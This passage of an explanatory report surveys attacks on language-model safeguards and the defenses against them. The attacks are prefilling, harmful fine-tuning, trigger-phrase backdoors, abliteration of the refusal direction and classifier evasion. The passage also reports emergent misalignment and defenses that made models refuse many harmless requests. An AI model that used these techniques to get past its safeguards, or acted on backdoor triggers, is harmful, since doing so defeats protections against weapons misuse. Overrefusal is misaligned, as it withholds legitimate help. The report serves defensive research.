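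Kwon also blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas blocking the same amount of attention to other text gave a refusal rate of 1%. The effect was similar in the base model, which had no safety training. Blocking attention to the prefill cut its rate of harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking attention to other text left the rate at 64%.

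Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly because language models continue whatever text they are given, and that it doesn't need to switch off a special safety mechanism. Kwon ran most of these interventions on one very small model and identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. But the main effects also appeared in a second model family, and the base-model result held in a 7-billion-parameter model.

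A prefill doesn't affect a monitor that reads only the request. However, a reworded request could still get past the monitor, and someone running the model on their own computer could leave the monitor out.

### FAR.AI's test of newer models

Most earlier studies of prefilling covered a few models and a few kinds of opening. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI published a much larger test of 50 configurations of open-weight models from six developers. They used 23 prefill strategies, with five variants of each for every request. The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That makes 115 prefilled answers per request and 20,585 per model.

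An openly available model with its refusals removed wrote the prefills for 20 of the strategies, and short programs produced the other three by altering existing prefills. An attacker would therefore need little skill to write them.

Two language models judged each answer without seeing the prefill. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the answer would help someone do harm, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. An answer counted as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 4 and the second called it harmful. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did. The researchers then reported two rates:

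- The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the single most successful strategy worked. It describes an attacker who has found one good method and tries it five times.
- The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 strategies worked. It describes an attacker who is willing to try all 115 prefills.

If one strategy worked on half the requests and another worked on the other half, the best-strategy rate would be 50% and the any-strategy rate would be 100%.

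The comparison without prefills was fairer than those in many jailbreak studies. Each model received each plain request 115 times, and the researchers divided the answers into 23 groups of five to calculate both rates. Repeating the plain requests, with no prefill, got harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 on 83% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently.

With prefills, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct. For nearly every model, close to 100% of requests succeeded with at least one strategy. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with success rates of about 32% for the best single strategy and 75% for at least one strategy. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

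Across six large models, an opening that made a general promise to help worked on 19.6% of requests on average, and a promise that named the topic worked on 47.1%. The most successful strategy, imitating internal system messages, worked on 73.7%. Tests that use only a simple agreeable opening can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

### Prefilling a model's reasoning

An attacker can prefill a reasoning model's chain of thought or its final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the chain of thought. Many models then wrote detailed harmful instructions while reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense for open-weight models because the person running one can read everything it writes. The resulting success rates would overstate the danger for a service that hides the reasoning from its users.

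GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, resisted prefills in its reasoning fairly well. Even with all strategies combined, they succeeded on only 25% of requests to the 120-billion-parameter version. Leaving the reasoning stage empty and prefilling the final answer raised the rate to at least 99%. The high figures for GPT-OSS above come from this setup.

Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. On a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. This loss would matter for harmful requests that need careful calculation, but perhaps little for those that mainly need facts.

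The researchers therefore wrote prefills tailored to two of the models. These imitated each model's usual reasoning about whether a request is safe but steered it to the wrong conclusion. For GPT-OSS, this worked as often as the best general strategy, produced longer answers, and lowered scores on the mathematics problems by only 4.8 points. The next table also includes abliterated models, which are open-weight models whose refusal direction has been removed without retraining. The researchers gave these models each request five times with no prefill.

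| Model | Best general strategy | Any general strategy | Tailored prefill | Abliterated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2% | at least 99% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | about 32% | 75% | 54.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | nearly 100% | – | 91.6% |

The rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking rose to 83.8% when the attacker cut the reasoning short after the tailored prefill. The model's resistance to the general strategies was real progress, but it depended partly on the attacker not having studied it.

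The study's requests mostly asked for general information, so the results may not carry over to difficult technical problems. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Each of the 115 tries also gave the judges another chance to make a mistake. Requiring both judges to agree reduces that risk, and the comparison without prefills allowed the same number of tries.

### Using the opening for defense

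If the first tokens largely decide the rest of an answer, a developer can also put a better safeguard there. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained models to begin every answer by briefly assessing what the user wants and explicitly deciding whether to comply or refuse, before writing the reply. In one version of the training, a simple rule rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation.

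The defense targeted multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Averaged over five tests, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. The models also refused harmless requests more often. On one test, Llama's rate of needless refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so they didn't adapt to the defense.

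Ma and colleagues also tested whether the reply would follow the decision if they overwrote it. Forcing a refusal led to a safe reply every time, even before the training, but overwriting could also make replies less safe. An attacker who can prefill the answer could therefore try to write the decision too. The researchers report that training also made the reply itself harder to corrupt, but their benchmarks tested multi-turn jailbreaks, not prefilling. The method looks most useful where the attacker can't write any part of the model's answer.

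### Closing the route on hosted models

A company that hosts its own model can create that condition by refusing prefills. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic let customers steer Claude with prefills, and that attackers could use them too. Anthropic withdrew prefilling from its public API with Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* is dated February 2026. According to the *Model Migration Guide*, requests with a prefill fail on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and developers should usually use a setting that specifies the output format instead.

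Removing prefilling from Claude 4.6 inconvenienced customers with no interest in jailbreaks. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax published a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the answer with the same text, and complained that Anthropic had given no notice. The model can decline that instruction, whereas a prefill is already part of the answer when the model starts writing.

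A customer's forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces the error message, which reads "the conversation must end with a user message." The message doesn't include a reason for the rule, and the withdrawal alone doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to stop jailbreaks.

The rule applies only to the end of the conversation. Customers can still include complete assistant replies earlier in the conversation, even invented ones, so testers can still examine how the model responds to a false history. Invented replies are weaker than a prefill in one respect, because the model still writes its next answer from the first word and can refuse. Anthropic has since restricted some changes to earlier parts of a conversation as well, as *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains.

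Developers of open-weight models can't disable prefilling, because they don't run the software that assembles the model's input. Anyone who downloads the weights can add tokens to the start of an answer with a few lines of code and leave out any filter that came with the model. Struppek and colleagues note that several companies' APIs also support prefilling.

Developers of downloadable models have to build resistance to prefilling into the weights, for example by training on recovery examples. But a person who can prefill a downloaded model can also retrain it, and the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

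## Harmful fine-tuning and the training meant to resist it

Harmful fine-tuning trains away a model's refusals. Attackers can do this to a model they download or to a hosted one, since some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API.

### Undoing refusals with 100 examples

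*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and others, examined how fine-tuning affects refusals and warned that existing safeguards covered people who used a finished model but not people who could retrain one. By then, Meta had released its Llama models and OpenAI had begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most direct attack fine-tunes a model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

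In their 2024 study of shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues repeated this attack on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before the attack, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Each step used at most 64 examples, so after six steps the model had seen each example only three or four times. The researchers describe the cost of such attacks as negligible.

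Shallow safety alignment helps explain the speed. The chat model gives the opening words of a compliant answer a very low probability, so its prediction errors and the gradients that change its weights are largest there. After a few fine-tuning steps, the model's predictions had shifted far more for the first few tokens of an answer than for later ones. Little else had to change, because the model already continued harmful openings much as its base version did.

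The 2023 paper also showed that harmless training data could weaken refusals, though less than harmful data did. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to summarize chats, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and training on school mathematics to only 3.3%. Gemma's rate rose by at most about one percentage point on the same three datasets. The effect depends on the model and the data, so a developer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose needs to retest its refusals.

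### What a fine-tuning service can check

A company that offers fine-tuning can scan the uploaded examples, test the retrained model before the customer gets it, and keep other protections around it. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists input filters, rate limits, monitoring and the power to revoke access as advantages of hosted models. But two of the attacks from 2023 suggest how a customer could get past checks on the training itself.

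In one fine-tuning attack, the examples teach the model that it is an obedient assistant that agrees to every request. They don't need to contain dangerous information, so a filter looking for it could miss them. After this training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.5% of test requests and Gemma to 83.6%.

The other attack creates a backdoor. Half the training examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and the other half pair harmful requests that include a trigger phrase with harmful answers. The retrained Llama 2 answered 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. For Gemma, the rates were 2.0% and 82.3%. A company that tested the retrained Gemma on harmful requests without the trigger would see almost nothing wrong. A filter that scans the training examples might catch this attack, but only if it recognizes the harmful answers.

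Training a model on bad advice about one subject can also make it give harmful replies about others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Some of the models then gave harmful replies to unrelated, harmless questions. One model trained on the financial advice suggested street racing to a bored user. Other researchers had named this effect emergent misalignment. A company that screened training data to prevent it would have to judge whether the advice in each example was sound, which is harder than looking for requests about weapons or malware.

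### Newer open-weight models

Later models have not become much harder to retrain. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones from a sentiment-classification dataset. The model then gave harmful answers to 76.6% of test requests. Guo and others claim, in the title of a 2026 paper that Kuo and colleagues cite, that 1,000 harmless examples alone can make a model unlearn refusal.

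Orgad and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on only 30 harmful examples, then prefilled the start of their answers. Another language model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median rating was 9 for all three models.

These models date from 2024 and are small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over.

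### Protecting the first tokens during training

Qi and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens, a company could limit changes to those tokens. They replaced the usual training objective with one that minimizes the average of

−Σₜ (2 / βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log [P_new(yₜ) / P_old(yₜ)]),

where yₜ is token t of the example answer, P_old is the original model's probability for it and P_new is the retrained model's. Both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and βₜ sets how strongly the objective resists change at position t.

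The effect is easier to see in the gradients. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this objective multiplies the gradient for each token by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + ρₜ^βₜ),

where ρₜ is the new probability divided by the old one. At the start of training, ρₜ and wₜ are both 1, so the model learns at the normal rate. Suppose training has made a token 10 times as likely as before. If β is 2, w is 2/101, or about 0.02, and the model almost stops learning from that token. If β is 0.1, w is still about 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

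The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the new objective.

| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, new objective | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
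| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models still learned their ordinary tasks. The biggest loss was in mathematics, where Llama 2 reached 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%. The method is therefore attractive for a hosted service, which could apply it to every customer's training job without first deciding which customers are malicious.

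However, the attacks in this test were not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the objective would concentrate on the later tokens, which the objective barely constrains. The method also has to be enforced, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary objective instead. Protection for open-weight models therefore has to survive training that the developer doesn't control.

### TAR and SEAM

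Two methods try to build this kind of protection into the weights before release. Tamirisa and others published TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, in 2025. During training, the developer simulates an attacker. At each step, the program takes the current model through several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how strongly the result prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights to make the attacked version prefer refusals. In short, TAR minimizes

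E[L(weights after a simulated attack)],

where L is the penalty for preferring harmful answers and E is the average over attacks. A second term preserves the model's usefulness by penalizing errors on harmless text and changes in its internal activations.

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in 2025, accepts that an attacker may retrain the model but tries to make the retraining ruin it. Let g_harm be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and g_good the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. An attacker reduces the first error by moving the weights a small distance η against g_harm. This changes the error on ordinary answers by about

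−η × |g_harm| × |g_good| × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the ordinary error falls too. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1 and the ordinary error rises. SEAM trains the model to push cos φ toward −1, so that each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. It also trains the model to make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable.

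Both methods are designed to resist an attacker who retrains the model. Kuo and colleagues question whether retraining is necessary, because the model already learned much harmful knowledge in pre-training. Fine-tuning often just removes the refusals, and someone with the weights can do that in ways that take less effort.

### The refusal direction and abliteration

As a language model processes a request, each layer of its network adds to a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and others reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space accounts for much of a model's tendency to refuse. To find it, researchers subtract the average activation for a set of harmless requests from the average for a set of harmful ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the refusal direction, r.

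Removing this direction from an activation h leaves

h′ = h − (h · r) r,

where h · r measures how far h extends along r. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The rest of the activation is unchanged, which helps explain why the model can usually still write fluent, knowledgeable answers.

Abliteration makes the removal permanent by altering the weights so that the affected layers add nothing along r, or much less than before. The calculation uses a few hundred example requests and no training. Arditi and others demonstrated the underlying attack on 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and open-source tools now automate the edit.

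Researchers still disagree about whether refusal depends on a single direction. Brugere and colleagues cite one study that found several independent directions and another that found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although changing any of them had nearly the same effect. A defender has to worry about every such direction, because an attacker needs only one that works.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

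Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefilling, two attacks that involve no training. They applied both defenses to Llama 3.1 8B themselves and used three sets of harmful requests. An older Llama model trained as a judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

For abliteration, they edited one layer at a time at three strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of the 32-layer model. The attack counted as successful on a request if any version answered it. The prefill was a single generic opening. The table gives attack success rates.

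| Request set | Defense | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
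| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM reduced harmful answers when nobody attacked the model, but abliteration still succeeded on more than 70% of requests in every set. SEAM's main defense works by corrupting a training run, so an attacker who does no training never triggers it.

A single edit chosen at random succeeded on only 4% to 5% of requests to the SEAM model, so the result from 96 tries exaggerates what one edit can do. But an attacker can first test the edits on other requests and keep the best ones. With five edits chosen this way, success reached 69% on BeaverTails, 95% on AdvBench and 90% on HarmBench, so the extra tries can't account for most of SEAM's failure.

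TAR's results are harder to interpret. On BeaverTails, the best single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 6% of requests, about the same as no attack, so much of the rise to 26% may come from having 96 chances. But on AdvBench, a single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 30%, compared with 4% without an attack.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for the full search against TAR. The main comparison gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while a breakdown by number of tries gives 68% and 77%. The breakdown includes 52% on HarmBench after just five random edits, so the 33% can't come from the same runs. If 77% is right, TAR loses most of its apparent advantage on HarmBench.

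The choice of judge mattered too. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge to compare abliteration with actual fine-tuning on the mixture of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples.

| Defense | Success after fine-tuning | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |

TAR's rate under abliteration was 83% here and 26% in the main comparison. TAR did better than SEAM both times, so the ranking seems more reliable than either number. In the table, TAR also offered some protection against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for, while SEAM offered very little. SEAM is supposed to leave the attacker with a broken model, but many of the model's answers were still good enough for the judge to call harmful.

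TAR's protection also varied by model. With TAR applied to models of one or two billion parameters, abliteration succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests to Llama, 26% to Qwen and 76% to Gemma.

TAR also made the model less capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% without either defense, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Abliterating the original model lowered its score by only one point. Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, and TAR's creators might have chosen better settings. But few developers would accept a 20-point loss for a default protection.

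### Why one prefill added little

The prefill had a small effect in the main comparison. It raised SEAM's rates by 4 to 9 points and TAR's by at most 9, and on HarmBench TAR's rate fell by 2 points. The undefended model resisted this prefill almost as well, so the small effect may not be due to the defenses.

Kuo and colleagues used the same vague offer of help for every request. Struppek and colleagues had found that such general promises worked far less often than the best prefills. They could get harmful answers to almost any request from nearly every model by trying many different prefills. The undefended Llama's rates of 10% to 20% are in line with their results for a general promise. Qi and colleagues got higher rates from Llama 2 by using the first words of a real harmful answer to each request.

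The attacks also had different numbers of chances per request, 96 for abliteration and one for prefilling, so the table can't show which is stronger. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that optimized prefills could do better. Even their fixed prefill raised the success rate from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model with SEAM.

### Training a model to survive abliteration

Kuo and colleagues responded with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which copies TAR's approach but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. At each step, ART removes the refusal direction where this helps an attacker most, then changes the weights to make harmful answers less likely in the edited model.

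On Llama 3.1 8B, ART, which simulates abliteration, reduced that attack's success rate from 99.0% to 65.0% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded on 76.8% of requests. Combining ART with TAR reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 43.0%, but abliteration still succeeded on 67.0% of requests.

INSEP, from a group at JPMorgan Chase, tries to stop the attacker from finding the direction at all. Abliteration depends on a clear gap between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues measure this gap along the refusal direction as

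d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless).

INSEP makes d small. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, it cut d from about 15 to less than 0.01. Before training, the two averages were 2.13 units apart and activations within each group typically varied by 0.39, so the groups hardly overlapped. After training, the averages were 0.09 apart and the variation was 1.33. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other now gets mostly noise, and removing it has little effect on the model's refusals.

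Other terms in the training loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Like recovery examples, INSEP also trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening. Other combinations of the model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The model kept refusing after the researchers removed the best such combination from its activations.

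Brugere and colleagues tested seven defenses, including ART, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the models with four kinds of weight editing and with prefilling. A classifier scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full compliance). The table shows the scores averaged over the models.

| Attack | No defense | ART | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic abliteration | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.080 |
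| Abliteration with a correction for the average activation | 0.462 | 0.386 | 0.104 |
| Removal of several local directions | 0.418 | 0.351 | 0.113 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.081 |
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.036 |

INSEP had the lowest average for three of the five attacks. A defense called LAT did better on the other two, prefilling and abliteration with a correction for the average activation, but partly by damaging the model. With LAT, for example, Llama 3.2 1B gave almost no harmful answers but also refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm, answer quality and general knowledge in one score. On this score, INSEP averaged 0.799, the next-best defense 0.563 and the undefended models 0.469.

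INSEP's developers ran these tests themselves, and most of the attackers estimated the refusal direction from the same public collections of requests that INSEP trained on. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who used a different collection got a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. But when attackers could read the activations at any of the last five tokens of the request, the worst-case score on that model rose to 0.328. Covering all five positions in INSEP's training lowered it to 0.133 but required more training. The researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts the search for a direction to the defended model.

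INSEP also gives almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 training steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. The other defenses did about as badly, which is why Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison. Leaving it out makes sense for ranking defenses against abliteration, but a person who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them if abliteration fails.

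### Disabling the weights that produce harmful answers

Every method so far tries to make refusals harder to remove. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing. For each weight W, they calculated

W × (gradient of the error on harmful answers with respect to W).

If this number is strongly negative, setting W to zero should make harmful answers much less probable. They did the same for ordinary answers and left unchanged any weight that mattered for those. They set only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights to zero, which is about 70,000 to 140,000 weights in a model with 14 billion.

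They then tested the models with prefilling, both alone and after a separate edit that disabled refusals. The table uses the same 0-to-1 harm score as INSEP's tests. It shows the largest reduction in that score achieved without lowering trivia test results by more than five percentage points.

| Model | Prefilling, before | Prefilling, after | Refusals disabled and prefilling, before | Refusals disabled and prefilling, after |
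|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

These are the best results from a range of settings. Another experiment used the weights chosen for the paper's main tests, and its scores after the combined attack were higher, at 0.35 for Llama, 0.13 for Qwen 14B and 0.46 for Qwen 32B. The reduction was still large for two of the three models.

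Removing weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger.

The results suggest that safety training affects more than the first few words of a response. Orgad and colleagues compared checkpoints that the developers of OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, released from each stage of training. With refusals disabled, removing the chosen weights reduced harm by 38.5% in the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning and by 83.1% in the one from the next stage, a form of preference training called DPO. Preference training may therefore concentrate the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights, as well as teaching the model to refuse. The comparison can't separate the effect of DPO from that of additional training in general.

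The method also affected how the models responded to harmless questions on subjects close to harmful ones. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually answered but often apologized first.

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the harmful answers. Many of these were less useful than the original models' answers, and some were formatted as instructions but lacked the substance. An automatic classifier scored some of these empty answers nearly the same as detailed ones. Orgad and colleagues present the work as a way to understand models and don't claim to offer a deployable defense.

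### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

These defenses leave harmful knowledge in the model, so Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing that knowledge. Removing it after training looks difficult. When Orgad and colleagues tried their weight-removal method on factual knowledge, they couldn't separate the facts from the model's other abilities.

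Developers can instead filter the pre-training data so that the model never learns the material, though this costs far more than refusal training. Abliteration and prefilling only draw out what a model has already learned, so against a filtered model they would get past refusals but produce answers with little dangerous detail. An attacker using fine-tuning would first have to collect the missing information and train the model on it.

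An attacker who has that information could also put it in the request and ask the model to explain or apply it. Filtering also can help only where the harm depends on specialized knowledge, as with biological weapons. It can't keep a model from writing harassing messages, because that takes only ordinary language, which a developer can't remove from the training data.

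## Classifiers and interface limits around hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can surround it with protections that customers can't remove. In late 2026 these usually combine refusal training with classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for harmful content. Companies also monitor accounts and ban abusive ones, limit their most dangerous capabilities to approved customers, and restrict the interface, as Anthropic did when it withdrew prefilling.

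### One request through the layers

Suppose a customer uses the API to send Claude Opus 5.5 a disguised question about making a biological weapon. The steps below combine Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 with the classifier design Anthropic published for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the details for Opus 5.5 may differ.

1. The API checks whether the account may use the model and whether the request has a permitted form.
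2. As the model reads the request, a small program called a probe scores the model's internal activations for signs of harm. If the score is high, a separate language model trained as a classifier scores the conversation too, and the system can stop there.
3. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training.
4. If the model starts to help, the scoring continues while it writes, and the system can cut the answer off.
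5. When a classifier blocks the request, the customer's software receives a refusal marker that names the policy area, such as biology. The software can then pass the request to another model.
6. Anthropic can investigate accounts that keep triggering the classifiers, and ban them.

Opus 5.5 has classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. It also accepts fewer forms of request than before. The model returns its reasoning in signed blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message. A block stays valid only if everything before it is unchanged, including the system prompt and the list of tools. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the API by default rejects requests in which that earlier content has changed.

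Anthropic's guide gives a security reason for the same check on Claude Fable 5.1, which is to prevent people from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile set. Customers also can't switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning or force the model to use a tool, but the documentation doesn't present either limit as a safety measure.

Unlike all of these checks, restricted access requires the company to decide whom to trust before it receives a request. Restricting access is less useful if outsiders can build an equivalent tool. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test of whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

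### Training classifiers on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's method. The developers begin with a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of both kinds.

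Next, the developers expand this set of examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use another model to generate new attacks, and harmless requests written by contractors to help prevent false alarms. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the model that the classifiers protect.

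The first version had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so that the system can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. Training minimizes

λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σₜ error(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of that after t tokens. The first term steadies the training, and λ sets its weight.

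### The 2025 tests

Anthropic cared most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all requests in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a 10-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent, but real steps may not be.

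Anthropic first tested a prototype by red teaming, or having people attack it to find weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated over two months. The researchers estimate that participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "more than 3,000."

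None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could have sold a product that refused so much, so the result is little evidence of how well a usable one would resist attacks.

The researchers then built classifiers that needed less computing, covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted content. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

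A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test because people could adapt their attacks. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

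The demonstration was easier to attack than a live product in two ways. Attackers could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could fix a live product as soon as it noticed an attack.

### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier scored without the question needed to understand it.

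These tricks made the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Because the losses differed, the researchers worried that an attacker might find a trick that lowers accuracy even less.

They responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the input. It cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers. To save money, they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

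The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model has already computed. If a is the list of activations from all the model's layers at one token, the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(c · a + b),

where training sets c and b, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

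Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences and then differ, and ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% over the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score before squeezing and τ, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The training mostly ignores passages that score as harmless, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

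If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

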